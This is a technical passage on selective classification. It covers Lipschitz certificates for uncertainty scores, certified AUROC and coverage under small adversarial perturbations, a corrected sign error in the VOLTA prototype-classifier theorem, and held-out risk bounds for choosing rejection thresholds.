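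A system that can reject inputs can withstand larger perturbations than a classifier that must always answer, but in principle at most twice as large. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) starts with a system that labels a clean input correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every version of it perturbed by up to ε. He then constructs a classifier that correctly labels every version perturbed by up to ε/2, without rejecting any. When the original system rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of that input for one the system accepts and copies its label. The search always succeeds because the clean input is within that distance. Any accepted input it finds is within ε of the clean one, so its label is correct.

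The search is impractical for a large network, so the construction is mainly useful for checking whether reported results are plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published methods for detecting adversarial inputs. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

### Rankings and AUROC

Suppose input a scores lower than input b. A perturbation can raise u(a) by at most Lε and lower u(b) by at most Lε, so the order cannot change if

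u(b) − u(a) > 2Lε

If an attacker can perturb only one of the inputs, a gap of more than Lε is enough to preserve the ranking. *DePICT* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to the quantities that enter an optimisation problem, ranked by how strongly each one moves the best solution. The same m quantities stay at the top as long as conditions change by less than the gap between the scores in places m and m + 1, divided by 2L.

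A complete ranking of a large test set is almost impossible to certify. If 10,000 images have scores between 0 and 0.9, at least two neighbours in the ranking have scores that differ by no more than 0.00009. With L = 10, the bound guarantees their order only for perturbations smaller than 0.0000045.

The AUROC is easier to protect because it depends only on pairs of one bad and one good input. Under attack, it is at least the share of these pairs in which the bad input's score exceeds the good input's by more than 2Lε. For example, suppose four correct predictions have scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and three errors have scores 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60. The table gives the gap for each pair.

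| Error's score | Correct: 0.02 | Correct: 0.05 | Correct: 0.10 | Correct: 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Eleven of the twelve gaps are positive, so the AUROC is 11/12, or 0.92. If 2Lε = 0.2, only seven gaps are guaranteed to stay positive, so the guaranteed AUROC is 7/12, or 0.58. Subtracting 0.2 from every error's score and recomputing the AUROC gives the same number. An attack that could move every score by the full Lε in the harmful direction would lower the AUROC to exactly this value.

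If the attacker can perturb only the errors, the relevant gap is 0.1. Ten pairs then stay correctly ordered and an eleventh can at worst become a tie, so the guaranteed AUROC is 10.5/12, or about 0.88.

These calculations group inputs as correct or wrong by their unperturbed predictions, but a perturbation can change a prediction and move the input to the other group. This problem does not arise when the AUROC measures the detection of unfamiliar inputs, because a perturbed photograph of an unfamiliar object still shows an unfamiliar object.

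In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) measured this certified AUROC on images. They trained each network on a single class, such as the digit 2, and tested how well its score separated 1,000 new images of that class from 9,000 images of the other nine classes. The score approximates an image's distance to the edge of the region that the training images occupy. Because the score is 1-Lipschitz, they could compute the certified AUROC from only the scores and a shift of 2ε.

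| Training class | ε = 0 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 36/255 | ε = 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, average of ten | 95.5% | 93.2% | 89.9% | 78.4% | 57.5% |
| Digit 1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Digit 2 | 90.6% | 85.3% | 78.2% | 53.1% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-10, average of ten | 57.4% | 53.1% | 48.8% | 38.4% | 22.5% |

Without perturbations, the AUROCs for digits 1 and 2 differ by 9 points. At 36/255, the guaranteed AUROCs differ by 46 points. The gap is larger because the certificate counts only wide leads, whereas the AUROC counts narrow and wide leads equally. On CIFAR-10, the score is hardly better than chance even without perturbations, and the guaranteed AUROC is worse than chance from 16/255 onwards.

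A certified AUROC is a lower limit on the worst-case AUROC, and the AUROC under an actual attack is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might exist. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reports both, perturbing only the unfamiliar images and measuring perturbations in the maximum norm. For each image, an attack searches for the highest confidence that a perturbation can produce, and a separate calculation gives a confidence that no perturbation can exceed.

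### Gaps relative to the constant

The size of a gap is meaningful only relative to L, because rescaling a score also rescales its constant. Brau and colleagues make the same point about labels, because a large margin between the top two logits is not evidence of robustness unless their Lipschitz constant is known.

The prototype classifier has a constant of 10, so even at a common test radius of 36/255, or 0.141, the bound cannot certify any decision or the order of any pair, whatever the threshold. This radius is the smallest of four at which *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) reports certified accuracy. At this radius, Lε is 1.41, but with ten classes the score can only lie between 0 and 0.9, so the bound exceeds the score's whole range.

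Even an input with a score of almost zero has a certified radius of only 0.03 at a threshold of t = 0.3. Raising that radius to 36/255 would require a Lipschitz constant of about 2.1. The band guaranteed to separate accepted inputs with different labels is (1 − 2t)/10 wide, which is less than 0.1 for every positive threshold.

### Certificates from the logits

Because the constant of 10 has to cover ties between classes, it greatly overestimates how fast the scores of confident predictions can rise.

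A better certificate uses the log-odds of the score, ln(u/(1 − u)). With two classes, the log-odds are minus the margin between the scaled logits. With any number of classes, the earlier bound on the odds gives the log-odds a constant of 40 in the prototype classifier, twice that of a scaled logit. The certified radius is then

|ln(u/(1 − u)) − ln(t/(1 − t))| / 40

For u = 0.0001 and t = 0.1, the log-odds are −9.21 and −2.20. They differ by 7.01, so the radius is 0.175. The global constant gives a radius of (0.1 − 0.0001)/10, or 0.010. The logit radius is about 17.5 times as large and exceeds 36/255. Both certificates concern the same network and the same decision, but the first is calculated from the log-odds and the second from u and t directly.

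| Score, with t = 0.1 | Decision | Radius from the global constant | Radius from the log-odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | accept | 0.010 | 0.175 | 17.5 |
| 0.01 | accept | 0.009 | 0.060 | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | accept | 0.005 | 0.019 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | reject | 0.020 | 0.034 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | reject | 0.040 | 0.055 | 1.4 |

The radius computed from the log-odds is never smaller than the one computed from the score, because the score changes at most a quarter as fast as its log-odds. The difference is greatest for confident predictions and disappears as the score and the threshold both approach 1/2.

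The band between labels also becomes thicker. If the system accepts a as class i, the scaled logit of i exceeds that of any other class j by at least ln((1 − t)/t). If it accepts b as class j, the difference is at least as large in the opposite direction. Going from a to b therefore changes the difference by at least 2 ln((1 − t)/t), and in the prototype classifier the difference changes by at most 40 per unit of distance. Hence

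‖a − b‖ ≥ ln((1 − t)/t) / 20

With t = 0.1, the guaranteed thickness of the band is 0.110, compared with 0.08 from the earlier formula. With t = 0.056, it reaches 36/255 (about 0.141), which the score's own constant could not guarantee at any threshold. This proof compares a and b directly, so it does not rely on a tie on the line between them.

The ranking guarantee also improves in the example with seven predictions. Lε was 0.1, so the log-odds of each prediction can change by at most 0.4, and a pair keeps its order if its log-odds differ by more than 0.8. Ten of the twelve pairs meet this condition, which raises the guaranteed AUROC from 7/12 to 10/12. The errors at 0.20 and 0.45 can still score below the correct prediction at 0.30.

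Experiments by Sournac and colleagues suggest that a logarithmic scale also helps in training. Their network assigns each class a positive amount of evidence, and the class probabilities are proportional to these amounts. The training method penalises changes in the logarithm of the evidence when an attacker perturbs the image. Penalising changes in the probabilities instead lowered average accuracy over clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images from 71.5% to 64.6% and raised the AUGRC, for which lower is better, by more than 50%.

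A score equal to the distance to the decision boundary would be ideal for certification, because it has slope 1 almost everywhere and its global constant therefore gives the exact radius at every input. Leino and colleagues used this idea to show that one global constant can certify any finite set of inputs that a classifier can certify with local constants. They constructed a second classifier that makes the same predictions on those inputs and whose output grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary. They caution that training may not find such a network.

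### Certified coverage and worst-case selective risk

An operator usually wants guarantees for a whole stream of inputs. Certified coverage is the share of inputs that the system is certain to accept under every perturbation up to size ε:

certified coverage = (number of inputs with u ≤ t − Lε) / (number of inputs)

Worst-case selective risk is the highest error rate among accepted predictions that such perturbations can cause. An attacker can raise it by pushing errors below the threshold and correct predictions above it. Let E be the number of errors with u ≤ t + Lε and C the number of correct predictions with u ≤ t − Lε. If labels cannot change in a harmful way and E + C is positive, then

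worst-case selective risk ≤ E / (E + C)

For one minus the maximum softmax probability, labels are safe in this sense if Lε < 1/2 − t. A perturbation that turns a correct prediction into an accepted error must pass through a tie, where the score is at least 1/2, and then lower the score to t, a change of at least 1/2 − t. If Lε is larger, E must also include every correct prediction that could become an accepted error.

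With the same seven predictions, t = 0.38 and Lε = 0.1, the condition holds because 1/2 − t is 0.12. Without perturbations, the system accepts five predictions, one of them wrong, so coverage is 5/7 and selective risk is 20%. Under perturbation, the system is still certain to accept four predictions, including the error at 0.20, so certified coverage is 4/7. Selective risk is highest when the system accepts the error at 0.45 and rejects the correct prediction at 0.30. Two of the five accepted predictions are then wrong, and the risk is 40%. Coverage is lowest when the system rejects both, so the two worst cases cannot happen together.

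A system can achieve low worst-case risk by rejecting nearly everything, so risk should be reported alongside coverage. Sournac and colleagues therefore aim to minimise selective risk under attack while keeping coverage under attack above a set level. Measures that combine risk and coverage treat rejected inputs differently. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) counts an input as verified if the network either labels it correctly or rejects it, so a system that rejected everything would score perfectly on that measure alone. Tramèr allows rejection of perturbed inputs but counts rejection of a clean input as an error. On his measure, the seven predictions have a risk of 3/7, because four are correct and accepted, and perturbation cannot turn any of those four into an accepted error.

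Geifman and El-Yaniv define coverage and selective risk over the whole population of inputs, so a test set can only estimate them. A certificate is a proof for each tested image, but the certified coverage of future images is still an estimate. The engineer also needs separate data for choosing the threshold and for measuring its performance. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* found an overfitting error in the published guarantees of two earlier papers on label sets, and used a separate evaluation set to avoid it.

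### Changes that the norm measures badly

All these guarantees concern perturbations that are small in the chosen norm. Under large shifts, such as a new scanner or a different patient population, Lε exceeds the range of the score, so the bound does not limit how much the score can change.

Some changes that people barely notice are large in the Euclidean norm. Making every value in a CIFAR-10 image 0.05 brighter moves it by 2.77, about twenty times the common test radius. Even a score with a constant of 1 could take any value after such a change. Béthune and colleagues list the weakness of Euclidean distance between pixels as a limitation of their method. When they trained it on photographs of cats and tested it on dogs, its AUROC barely exceeded 55%.

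A certificate can be harmful when its radius is large enough to include changes that matter. Suppose a lesion in a greyscale scan covers 3×3 pixels and is 0.04 brighter than the tissue around it, or about ten grey levels. Adding or removing it changes the image by only 0.12 in the Euclidean norm. A certificate at radius 36/255 (about 0.14) then guarantees that the lesion cannot change the decision to accept the prediction, even though a radiologist may need to see it.

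## Does smoothness ensure that errors are rejected?

A Lipschitz score can be close to zero on a wrong prediction, so a system that relies on it can still accept errors. Ray and Srivastava state a theorem that seems to rule this out for VOLTA, their prototype classifier. The proof contains a sign error, and the corrected bound is so weak that a threshold below it rejects every input. VOLTA's score was useful for ranking predictions in experiments, but the theorem does not explain why.

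### The theorem

VOLTA's logits are cosines between the feature vector and the class prototypes, and its uncertainty score is one minus the maximum softmax probability at τ = 0.1. The theorem, titled "Deterministic Uncertainty Suffices for Selective Prediction", assumes that the pretrained feature extractor and the layers trained on top of it are both Lipschitz. Ray and Srivastava draw four conclusions:

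- The score u is Lipschitz.
- There is a number γ > 0 such that every misclassified input has a score of at least γ.
- The selective risk never rises as the threshold t rises.
- For any q between 0 and 1, a threshold just below γ gives a coverage of at least 1 − q. The selective risk is then at most the Bayes error (the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve) plus a term that vanishes as q approaches 0.

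The score is indeed Lipschitz if the feature vectors have a positive minimum length, which the proof asserts without a valid reason. The value of γ comes from a separate proposition. Suppose the classifier predicts class a but the true class is y, and let Δ be the gap between the two cosines:

Δ = w_a · ĥ(x) − w_y · ĥ(x)

The gap is positive because the classifier picks the class with the largest cosine. The proposition states that

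u(x) ≥ 1 − 1/(1 + exp(Δ/τ))

The right-hand side grows with Δ, so if the proposition were true, a network that strongly preferred a wrong class would have to be very uncertain about it.

### The sign error

The derivation starts correctly. The probability of class a is exp(w_a · ĥ/τ) divided by a sum over all classes. Keeping only the terms for a and y makes the sum smaller and the probability larger, so

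u(x) ≥ 1 − 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

Ray and Srivastava then replace exp(−Δ/τ) with exp(Δ/τ), citing the identity exp(−Δ) = 1/exp(Δ). The identity is true, but it does not allow this replacement. Putting the right-hand side over a common denominator gives

u(x) ≥ 1/(1 + exp(Δ/τ))

This valid bound equals one minus the published bound and falls towards zero as the network becomes more confident in the wrong class. The table compares the two bounds at τ = 0.1.

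| Gap Δ | Valid lower bound on u | Published lower bound on u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 |
| 1 | 0.000045 | 0.999955 |
| 2 | 0.000000002 | 0.999999998 |

A counterexample needs only two classes. Let the prototypes be (1, 0) for cat and (0, 1) for dog, and suppose the encoder maps a photograph of a dog to (1, 0). The gap is 1, and the scaled logits are 10 for cat and 0 for dog. The softmax gives cat a probability of 0.999955, so the uncertainty score is 0.000045, but the proposition requires a score of at least 0.999955. A system that rejects predictions with scores above 0.01 would accept this error.

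The published bound is also inconsistent with the range of the score. With two classes, the larger probability is at least 0.5, so u is at most 0.5. The published bound exceeds 0.5 for every positive gap, so it is false for every error of a two-class classifier. With ten classes, u is at most 0.9, and the bound is false whenever the gap exceeds 0.22.

The theorem's proof calculates γ from the smallest gap among all errors. Once the sign is corrected, the lowest score can belong to the error with the largest gap, so a valid γ requires an upper limit on the gap.

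### A floor under every score

Such a limit exists because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the gap is at most 2. Every error therefore has a score of at least 1/(1 + exp(20)), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which gives a positive γ. But correct predictions have the same lower bound, because their cosine gap is also at most 2 and the rest of the derivation does not use the true label. A threshold below this bound rejects every input. Coverage is then zero and the selective risk is undefined, whereas the proof gives it as zero.

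The minimum score can be higher for particular sets of prototypes. With ten prototypes at right angles, the largest cosine can exceed the average of the other nine by at most √(10/9), or 1.054. The odds u/(1 − u) are then at least 9 · exp(−10.54), so no input scores below about 0.00024. This minimum is also the same for correct and wrong predictions.

The theorem cannot be proved from its assumptions, because they concern only the network and not the true labels. Suppose the network correctly classifies the input with the lowest score. If that input had a different true label, the network, its Lipschitz constant and all its scores would stay the same, but the prediction with the lowest score would be an error. A useful lower bound on the scores of errors therefore needs a further assumption that connects labels to inputs or to scores.

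Smoothness can even guarantee that the system accepts an error. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove that if a prediction is stable within a distance ε of the feature vector and the encoder has a local constant L, the prediction is stable within ε/L of the input. They apply this to correctly classified inputs, but the same reasoning covers wrong predictions. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier has an encoder constant of 1 and feature vectors at least 0.5 long before scaling. The log-odds of its score then change by at most 40 per unit of distance. They would have to rise from −10 for the misclassified dog to −2.2 to reach a threshold of 0.1, so the system labels every image within 0.195 of the photograph a cat and accepts it. This exceeds the common test radius of 36/255, or 0.141.

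### Confident errors in trained networks

Trained networks do make errors with very low uncertainty scores. *CropCop* (2026) describes a compressed classifier for 120 plant-health classes. On its test images, 82 wrong predictions had a maximum softmax probability above 0.95, and 18 of those were above 0.99. None exceeded 0.999, so an uncertainty threshold of 0.001 would have rejected every error on these images, but a new image could still produce a more confident error.

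Gogulapati's ResNet-18 classified 92.9% of the test images correctly. With a threshold on the entropy of the softmax output, he accepted 84.8% of the images, and 2.05% of the accepted predictions were wrong. A threshold strict enough to exclude every error would have accepted less than 84.8% of the images, so it would also have rejected some correct predictions.

More training does not necessarily remove these errors. Geifman and colleagues saved copies of a network as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For the images on which the finished network was most confident, the ranking of correct and wrong predictions improved at first and later got worse. The finished network ranked them worse than almost all of its earlier copies. They compare this to overfitting, and they improved the ranking by taking confidence in easy images from earlier copies.

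Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, attribute part of the problem to how little of the feature vector the maximum softmax probability uses. Near any given input, this score has a single gradient direction. In a network with 768 features, small movements in the 767 perpendicular directions leave the score unchanged to first order, so it cannot be used to detect anything unusual about the input in those directions. Shin and Kim removed the main directions of variation from the features, measured how far the remainder lay from training images of the predicted class, and combined this distance with the softmax score. The combination's AUROC for ranking errors was at least as high as that of the softmax score alone in 379 of 385 comparisons on altered or unusual images.

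Whether adding a distance improves error detection depends on which distance is used. Gogulapati combined the maximum softmax probability and the entropy with a distance to the centre of the predicted class, and the AUROC for detecting errors fell from 0.924 to 0.881. Shin and Kim found that ordinary distances between features and classes mostly repeat information already in the softmax score, which may explain why Gogulapati's distance did not help.

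### Coverage and accuracy

The theorem's coverage guarantee is also wrong. The proof uses a threshold below γ so that the system accepts no errors, and then gives the classifier's accuracy as a lower bound on coverage. Accuracy is an upper bound, whatever the score, because the system accepts only inputs that the classifier gets right.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the best possible trade-off. For a classifier with accuracy A and a coverage c,

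lowest possible selective risk = 0 if c ≤ A, and 1 − A/c if c > A

VOLTA classifies 87.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, or about 877 out of 1,000. A system that accepts 950 of those 1,000 images must accept at least 73 errors, so its selective risk is at least 7.7% even with a perfect ranking.

The limit in terms of the Bayes error is also wrong. As q approaches 0, the system accepts every input, and its selective risk approaches VOLTA's error rate of 12.3%. Gogulapati's network had an error rate of 7.1% on the same test set, so the Bayes error is probably no higher than that, and a vanishing term cannot account for the difference.

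Real scores also usually fall short of the best trade-off between risk and coverage. Geifman and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network classified about 71% of test images correctly, so a perfect score could have accepted that share without an error. With the softmax score, about 6% of the accepted images were misclassified even at 50% coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot split the gap from the perfect trade-off into several sources, including noisy labels, a classifier too simple for the task, a poor ranking, too little data and changes in the data after training. The steepness of the score is not among them. A smoother score would reduce the gap only if it also improved the classifier or the ranking.

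### When a stricter threshold lowers the risk

The theorem states that selective risk never rises as t rises, which would mean that accepting more predictions never increases the error rate. The proof gives an argument for the opposite claim, that lowering t cannot increase the risk because it shrinks the set of accepted inputs. Both claims are false in general, even for a score with a small Lipschitz constant.

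As a counterexample, let inputs be numbers between 0 and 0.5 and let u(x) = x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Suppose the classifier is wrong at 0.1, right at 0.2 and wrong at 0.4.

| Threshold | Accepted | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Errors accepted / all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% |

As the threshold rises, the risk first falls and then rises. Lowering the threshold never adds errors to the accepted set, but it can increase their share of that set. The last column divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs, as the AUGRC does, so it never falls as the threshold rises.

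A simple condition determines the direction. Let C(t) be the coverage, R(t) the selective risk, and e(t) the error rate among inputs that score exactly t. If these vary smoothly, differentiating the risk gives

R′(t) = (C′(t)/C(t)) · (e(t) − R(t))

Tightening the threshold slightly therefore lowers the risk if the predictions at the threshold are wrong more often than the accepted predictions are on average. If e(t) never falls as t rises, a stricter threshold never increases the risk. An optimal score, as Geifman and colleagues define it, meets this condition because it ranks inputs by their chance of error. A Lipschitz bound does not restrict e(t).

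Average selective risk usually falls as the rejection threshold becomes stricter. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this on all five image and text datasets they tested in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. But the risk did not always fall within the group where the classifier was least accurate. For example, they trained a network to predict hair colour on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and divided the images by hair colour and gender. In the worst group, accuracy was below 50% without rejection and fell further as the threshold became stricter.

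Jones and colleagues explain this with a signed confidence, which is positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is then 69% without rejection, 82% when the system rejects predictions whose signed confidence has an absolute value below 1, and 91% when the cutoff is 2. If the mean is −0.5, accuracy is instead 31%, 18% and 9%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions, stricter thresholds raise accuracy if the classifier is right more than half the time and lower it if the classifier is wrong more than half the time.

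Even when a stricter threshold does no harm, it may help little. The compressed plant classifier in *CropCop* had a selective risk of about 0.32% at both 90% and 80% coverage. Rejecting another tenth of the images did not lower this risk, because the remaining errors were among the confident predictions.

An engineer who finds a threshold that meets a target selective risk α cannot assume that every stricter threshold also meets it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) assigns a loss of 0 to an accepted correct prediction, 1 to an accepted error and α to a rejection, so the average loss is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. A stricter threshold can raise or lower this average, because rejecting an error lowers its loss from 1 to α but rejecting a correct prediction raises its loss from 0 to α.

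### VOLTA's experimental results

Ray and Srivastava compared VOLTA with ten other methods, training each on CIFAR-10 with three random seeds. They measured accuracy and the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. They also used the AUROC to measure how well each method distinguished CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. The table shows the means for seven of the methods.

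| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic classifier | compares features with prototypes in a curved space | 87.1% | 0.092 | 0.861 |
| Mahalanobis | measures the distance to the nearest class mean | 86.5% | 0.045 | 0.856 |
| MC Dropout | averages ten runs with random units switched off | 87.2% | 0.019 | 0.842 |
| Taylor-Sensus | penalises variance among the logits in training | 88.6% | 0.089 | 0.823 |
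| VOLTA | compares normalised features with prototypes | 87.7% | 0.010 | 0.802 |
| SWAG | averages ten sampled sets of weights | 88.4% | 0.094 | 0.798 |
| Temperature scaling | fits one temperature after training | 87.0% | 0.027 | 0.777 |

VOLTA had the lowest calibration error, but four methods had a higher AUROC. Ray and Srivastava report that only MC Dropout and Mahalanobis were significantly better. This is hard to reconcile with their figures for the hyperbolic classifier. Its mean AUROC was 0.059 higher than VOLTA's, with a standard deviation of 0.008 for each method, and a t-test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.001.

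VOLTA's low calibration error is less reliable than it appears in the table. When Ray and Srivastava removed parts of VOLTA one at a time, the complete model in that experiment had a calibration error of 0.024, which is worse than MC Dropout's 0.019. Skipping the final temperature adjustment reduced VOLTA's error to 0.007. The calibration error also describes the probabilities at the fitted temperature, whereas the uncertainty score uses τ = 0.1, so the calibration error does not measure how well the score rejects errors.

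VOLTA also had an advantage in the comparison because its features came from a network pretrained on ImageNet, while the other methods used a small convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10. Some of the differences may come from the features instead of the method.

The AURC does measure how well the score ranks errors. VOLTA's was 0.0229 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.123 for a random ranking of the same predictions. Geifman and colleagues approximate the AURC of a perfect ranking, for a classifier with error rate ρ, by

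ρ + (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.123, the best possible AURC is 0.0079, which VOLTA would reach if some threshold accepted all the correct predictions and none of the errors. VOLTA's ranking is much better than chance, but its AURC is nearly three times that value, so it gave some errors higher confidence than some correct predictions.

Shin and Kim warn that AURC also depends on accuracy, so before comparing networks they subtract the best AURC possible at each network's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, VOLTA's AURC was 0.129 and Taylor-Sensus's was 0.157, but VOLTA was also more accurate, at 66.5% against 62.7%. Subtraction reduces the values to 0.066 and 0.077, so more than half of VOLTA's lead came from making fewer errors and the rest from ranking them better.

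Ray and Srivastava instead define this excess by subtracting ρ(1 − ρ) from the AURC. For VOLTA on CIFAR-10 that would give −0.085, but the excess cannot be negative, because no ranking is better than a perfect one. They also report a "selective AUC" of 0.977, which is one minus the AURC and so adds no evidence.

None of these measurements shows whether smoothness helped. Ray and Srivastava do not calculate a Lipschitz constant for VOLTA or compare versions with different constants. AUROC and AURC depend only on the order of the scores, so a smooth score and a steep one could have identical values for both.

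The encoder in the proof has fully connected layers and functions such as ReLU that act on each entry separately. The tested encoder adds layer normalisation, GELU and a shortcut. With PyTorch's default settings, it can still satisfy the theorem's assumption, but its two normalisation layers alone can multiply the bound by 100,000, making the bound too loose to usefully limit how much the score can change.

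## What further assumptions would turn smoothness into a guarantee of few errors?

The Lipschitz condition does not involve the true labels, so a guarantee of few errors needs something else to connect the score to them, which VOLTA's theorem lacked. Held-out labelled data can provide that connection for any score, smooth or not, as long as future inputs come from the same source. If the true label probabilities vary smoothly with the input, a system can bound the chance of error for each input. But the number of labels needed grows steeply with the input's dimension, and data cannot confirm that the probabilities are smooth. A third method predicts only where all sufficiently smooth classifiers that fit the known labels agree, so its predictions are correct if one of those classifiers is right everywhere.

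### Choosing the threshold on held-out data

Geifman and El-Yaniv gave a procedure that bounds the true selective risk, which can be higher than the risk measured on a test set. The operator chooses a target risk and a small probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. The procedure takes m labelled inputs that played no part in training, sorts them by score and tries k = ⌈log₂ m⌉ thresholds in a binary search. At each threshold it counts the accepted inputs, n, and the errors among them, e, and solves this equation for b:

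Σ_{j=0}^{e} (n choose j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ/k

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing at most e errors in n predictions when the true selective risk is b. If the true risk were higher than b, so few errors would be even less likely. Therefore b is an upper bound on the risk that fails with probability at most δ/k. Dividing δ by k accounts for the k attempts.

Suppose the operator has 1,000 labelled images and sets δ = 0.05. Then k = 10, and the right-hand side is 0.005. If a threshold accepts 800 images and 8 of those predictions are wrong, the observed risk is 1% and the bound is 2.3%. With 10,000 labelled images, 8,000 accepted and 80 wrong, the bound would be 1.3%. If the threshold accepted 800 of the original 1,000 images with no errors, the bound would still be 0.66%.

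Geifman and El-Yaniv used the maximum softmax probability as the score and set δ = 0.001. The table shows coverage and selective risk on separate test images.

| Dataset and network | Coverage, 2% target | Risk, 2% target | Coverage, 5% target | Risk, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.7% | 1.49% | 96.0% | 4.86% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 21.3% | 1.87% | 44.5% | 4.13% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 1.64% | 48.8% | 4.74% |

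All these risks are below their targets on the test images, but the reported bounds are smaller than those the equation gives. For a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the chosen threshold accepted about 3,900 of 5,000 calibration images, with about 31 errors. The equation gives a bound of 1.5% for these counts, but the paper reports 0.99%. The data therefore do not support the stated confidence of 99.9%.

The proof also treats the k thresholds as fixed in advance, although the binary search picks each one using the error counts so far. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which applies such bounds to a system that answers mathematics problems, avoids this problem either by dividing δ by the total number of candidate thresholds or by choosing the threshold on one labelled set and computing the bound on another. In the example with 8 errors in 800 predictions,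 allowing for 1,000 candidate thresholds raises the bound from 2.3% to 3.2%. If the operator had fixed the threshold beforehand using other data, the bound would be 1.8%.

None of this requires a Lipschitz score, because Geifman and El-Yaniv assume nothing about the score. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses their procedure to decide when to trust a molecule's identification from its mass spectrum. A poor score leaves the guarantee valid but reduces coverage. If the score is the same for every input and the classifier is wrong 12% of the time, no threshold can meet a 2% target, so the system has to reject every input.

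The guarantee applies to the average over accepted inputs, so a selective risk of 2% is compatible with a classifier that is always wrong on a group of patients who make up 2% of accepted cases. It also requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. Rabanser warns that after a change in the data, a system may reject too often or accept inputs unlike any in training. A Lipschitz bound can help if the change consists of small perturbations, as in some methods for conformal prediction under attack.

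### Why data alone cannot guarantee individual predictions

A doctor may want to bound the chance of error for a particular patient. *Pointwise Confidence scores with provable guarantees* (Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and Lechner, 2021) studies confidence scores that, with high probability over the training sample, do not overstate for any input the chance that a label is correct. A score of zero everywhere meets this requirement, so a useful score must also be well above zero for many inputs.

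They proved that no useful score exists if all we know is that some classifier in a given family has a low error rate. Suppose there are a million equally likely inputs, and a known classifier is right on all but one of them, but we don't know which one. Its error rate is one in a million. A sample of 1,000 labelled inputs will probably miss the exception, which could then be any of the remaining 999,000. A score that must never overstate confidence has to give the classifier's label zero confidence on all of those, so it can be positive on at most 0.1% of inputs. With the same sample size, a larger set of inputs makes that share as small as desired.

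Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, found a similar limit even for guarantees that hold only on average over inputs. With two classes, let η(x) be the probability that the label of input x is 1. Barber considered intervals that contain η(x) at least 95% of the time for every distribution of the data. If η(x) is 1/2 everywhere and no input repeats exactly, such intervals have an average length of at least 0.95, however large the sample. If η(x) is 0.1 everywhere, the minimum is 0.75.

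If no input appears twice in a sample, we cannot tell from it whether the labels are random or fixed. Each label could come from a fair coin tossed every time an input appears, or from a coin tossed once for every possible input, with the results kept. The labels in the sample have the same distribution in both cases. But η(x) is 1/2 in the first case and either 0 or 1 in the second, so a valid interval has to allow for both.

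### Assuming that the true labels vary smoothly

We can rule out the second case by assuming that the label probability is Lipschitz:

|η(x) − η(x′)| ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖

This is an assumption about the world, and λ is unrelated to the Lipschitz constant of any network. The assumption means that an input's labelled neighbours provide information about its own label. For example, if λ = 1, the label probabilities of two inputs 0.05 apart differ by at most 0.05.

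Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn this into a confidence score. They divide the input space [0, 1]^d into cubes of side r and find the share of labelled points in each cube whose label is 1. Two errors separate this share from η(x) at a given point of the cube. The sample may not match the cube's average, and η(x) may differ from that average by up to λ times the cube's diagonal, r√d. (The paper writes r√2, which is correct only in two dimensions.)

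In a simplified version of their calculation, let N be the number of cubes and n the number of labelled points in the cube that contains x. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all cubes at once:

η(x) ≥ (share with label 1) − √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)) − λr√d

In two dimensions, with r = 0.05, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, there are N = 400 cubes. If a cube contains 1,000 labelled points and 980 of them have label 1, the sampling error is at most 0.070 and the diagonal is 0.071. Label 1 is therefore correct with probability at least 0.98 − 0.070 − 0.071 = 0.84 at every point in the cube. Unlike a held-out selective risk, this bound applies to each individual input, but it is much weaker than the observed share of 98%.

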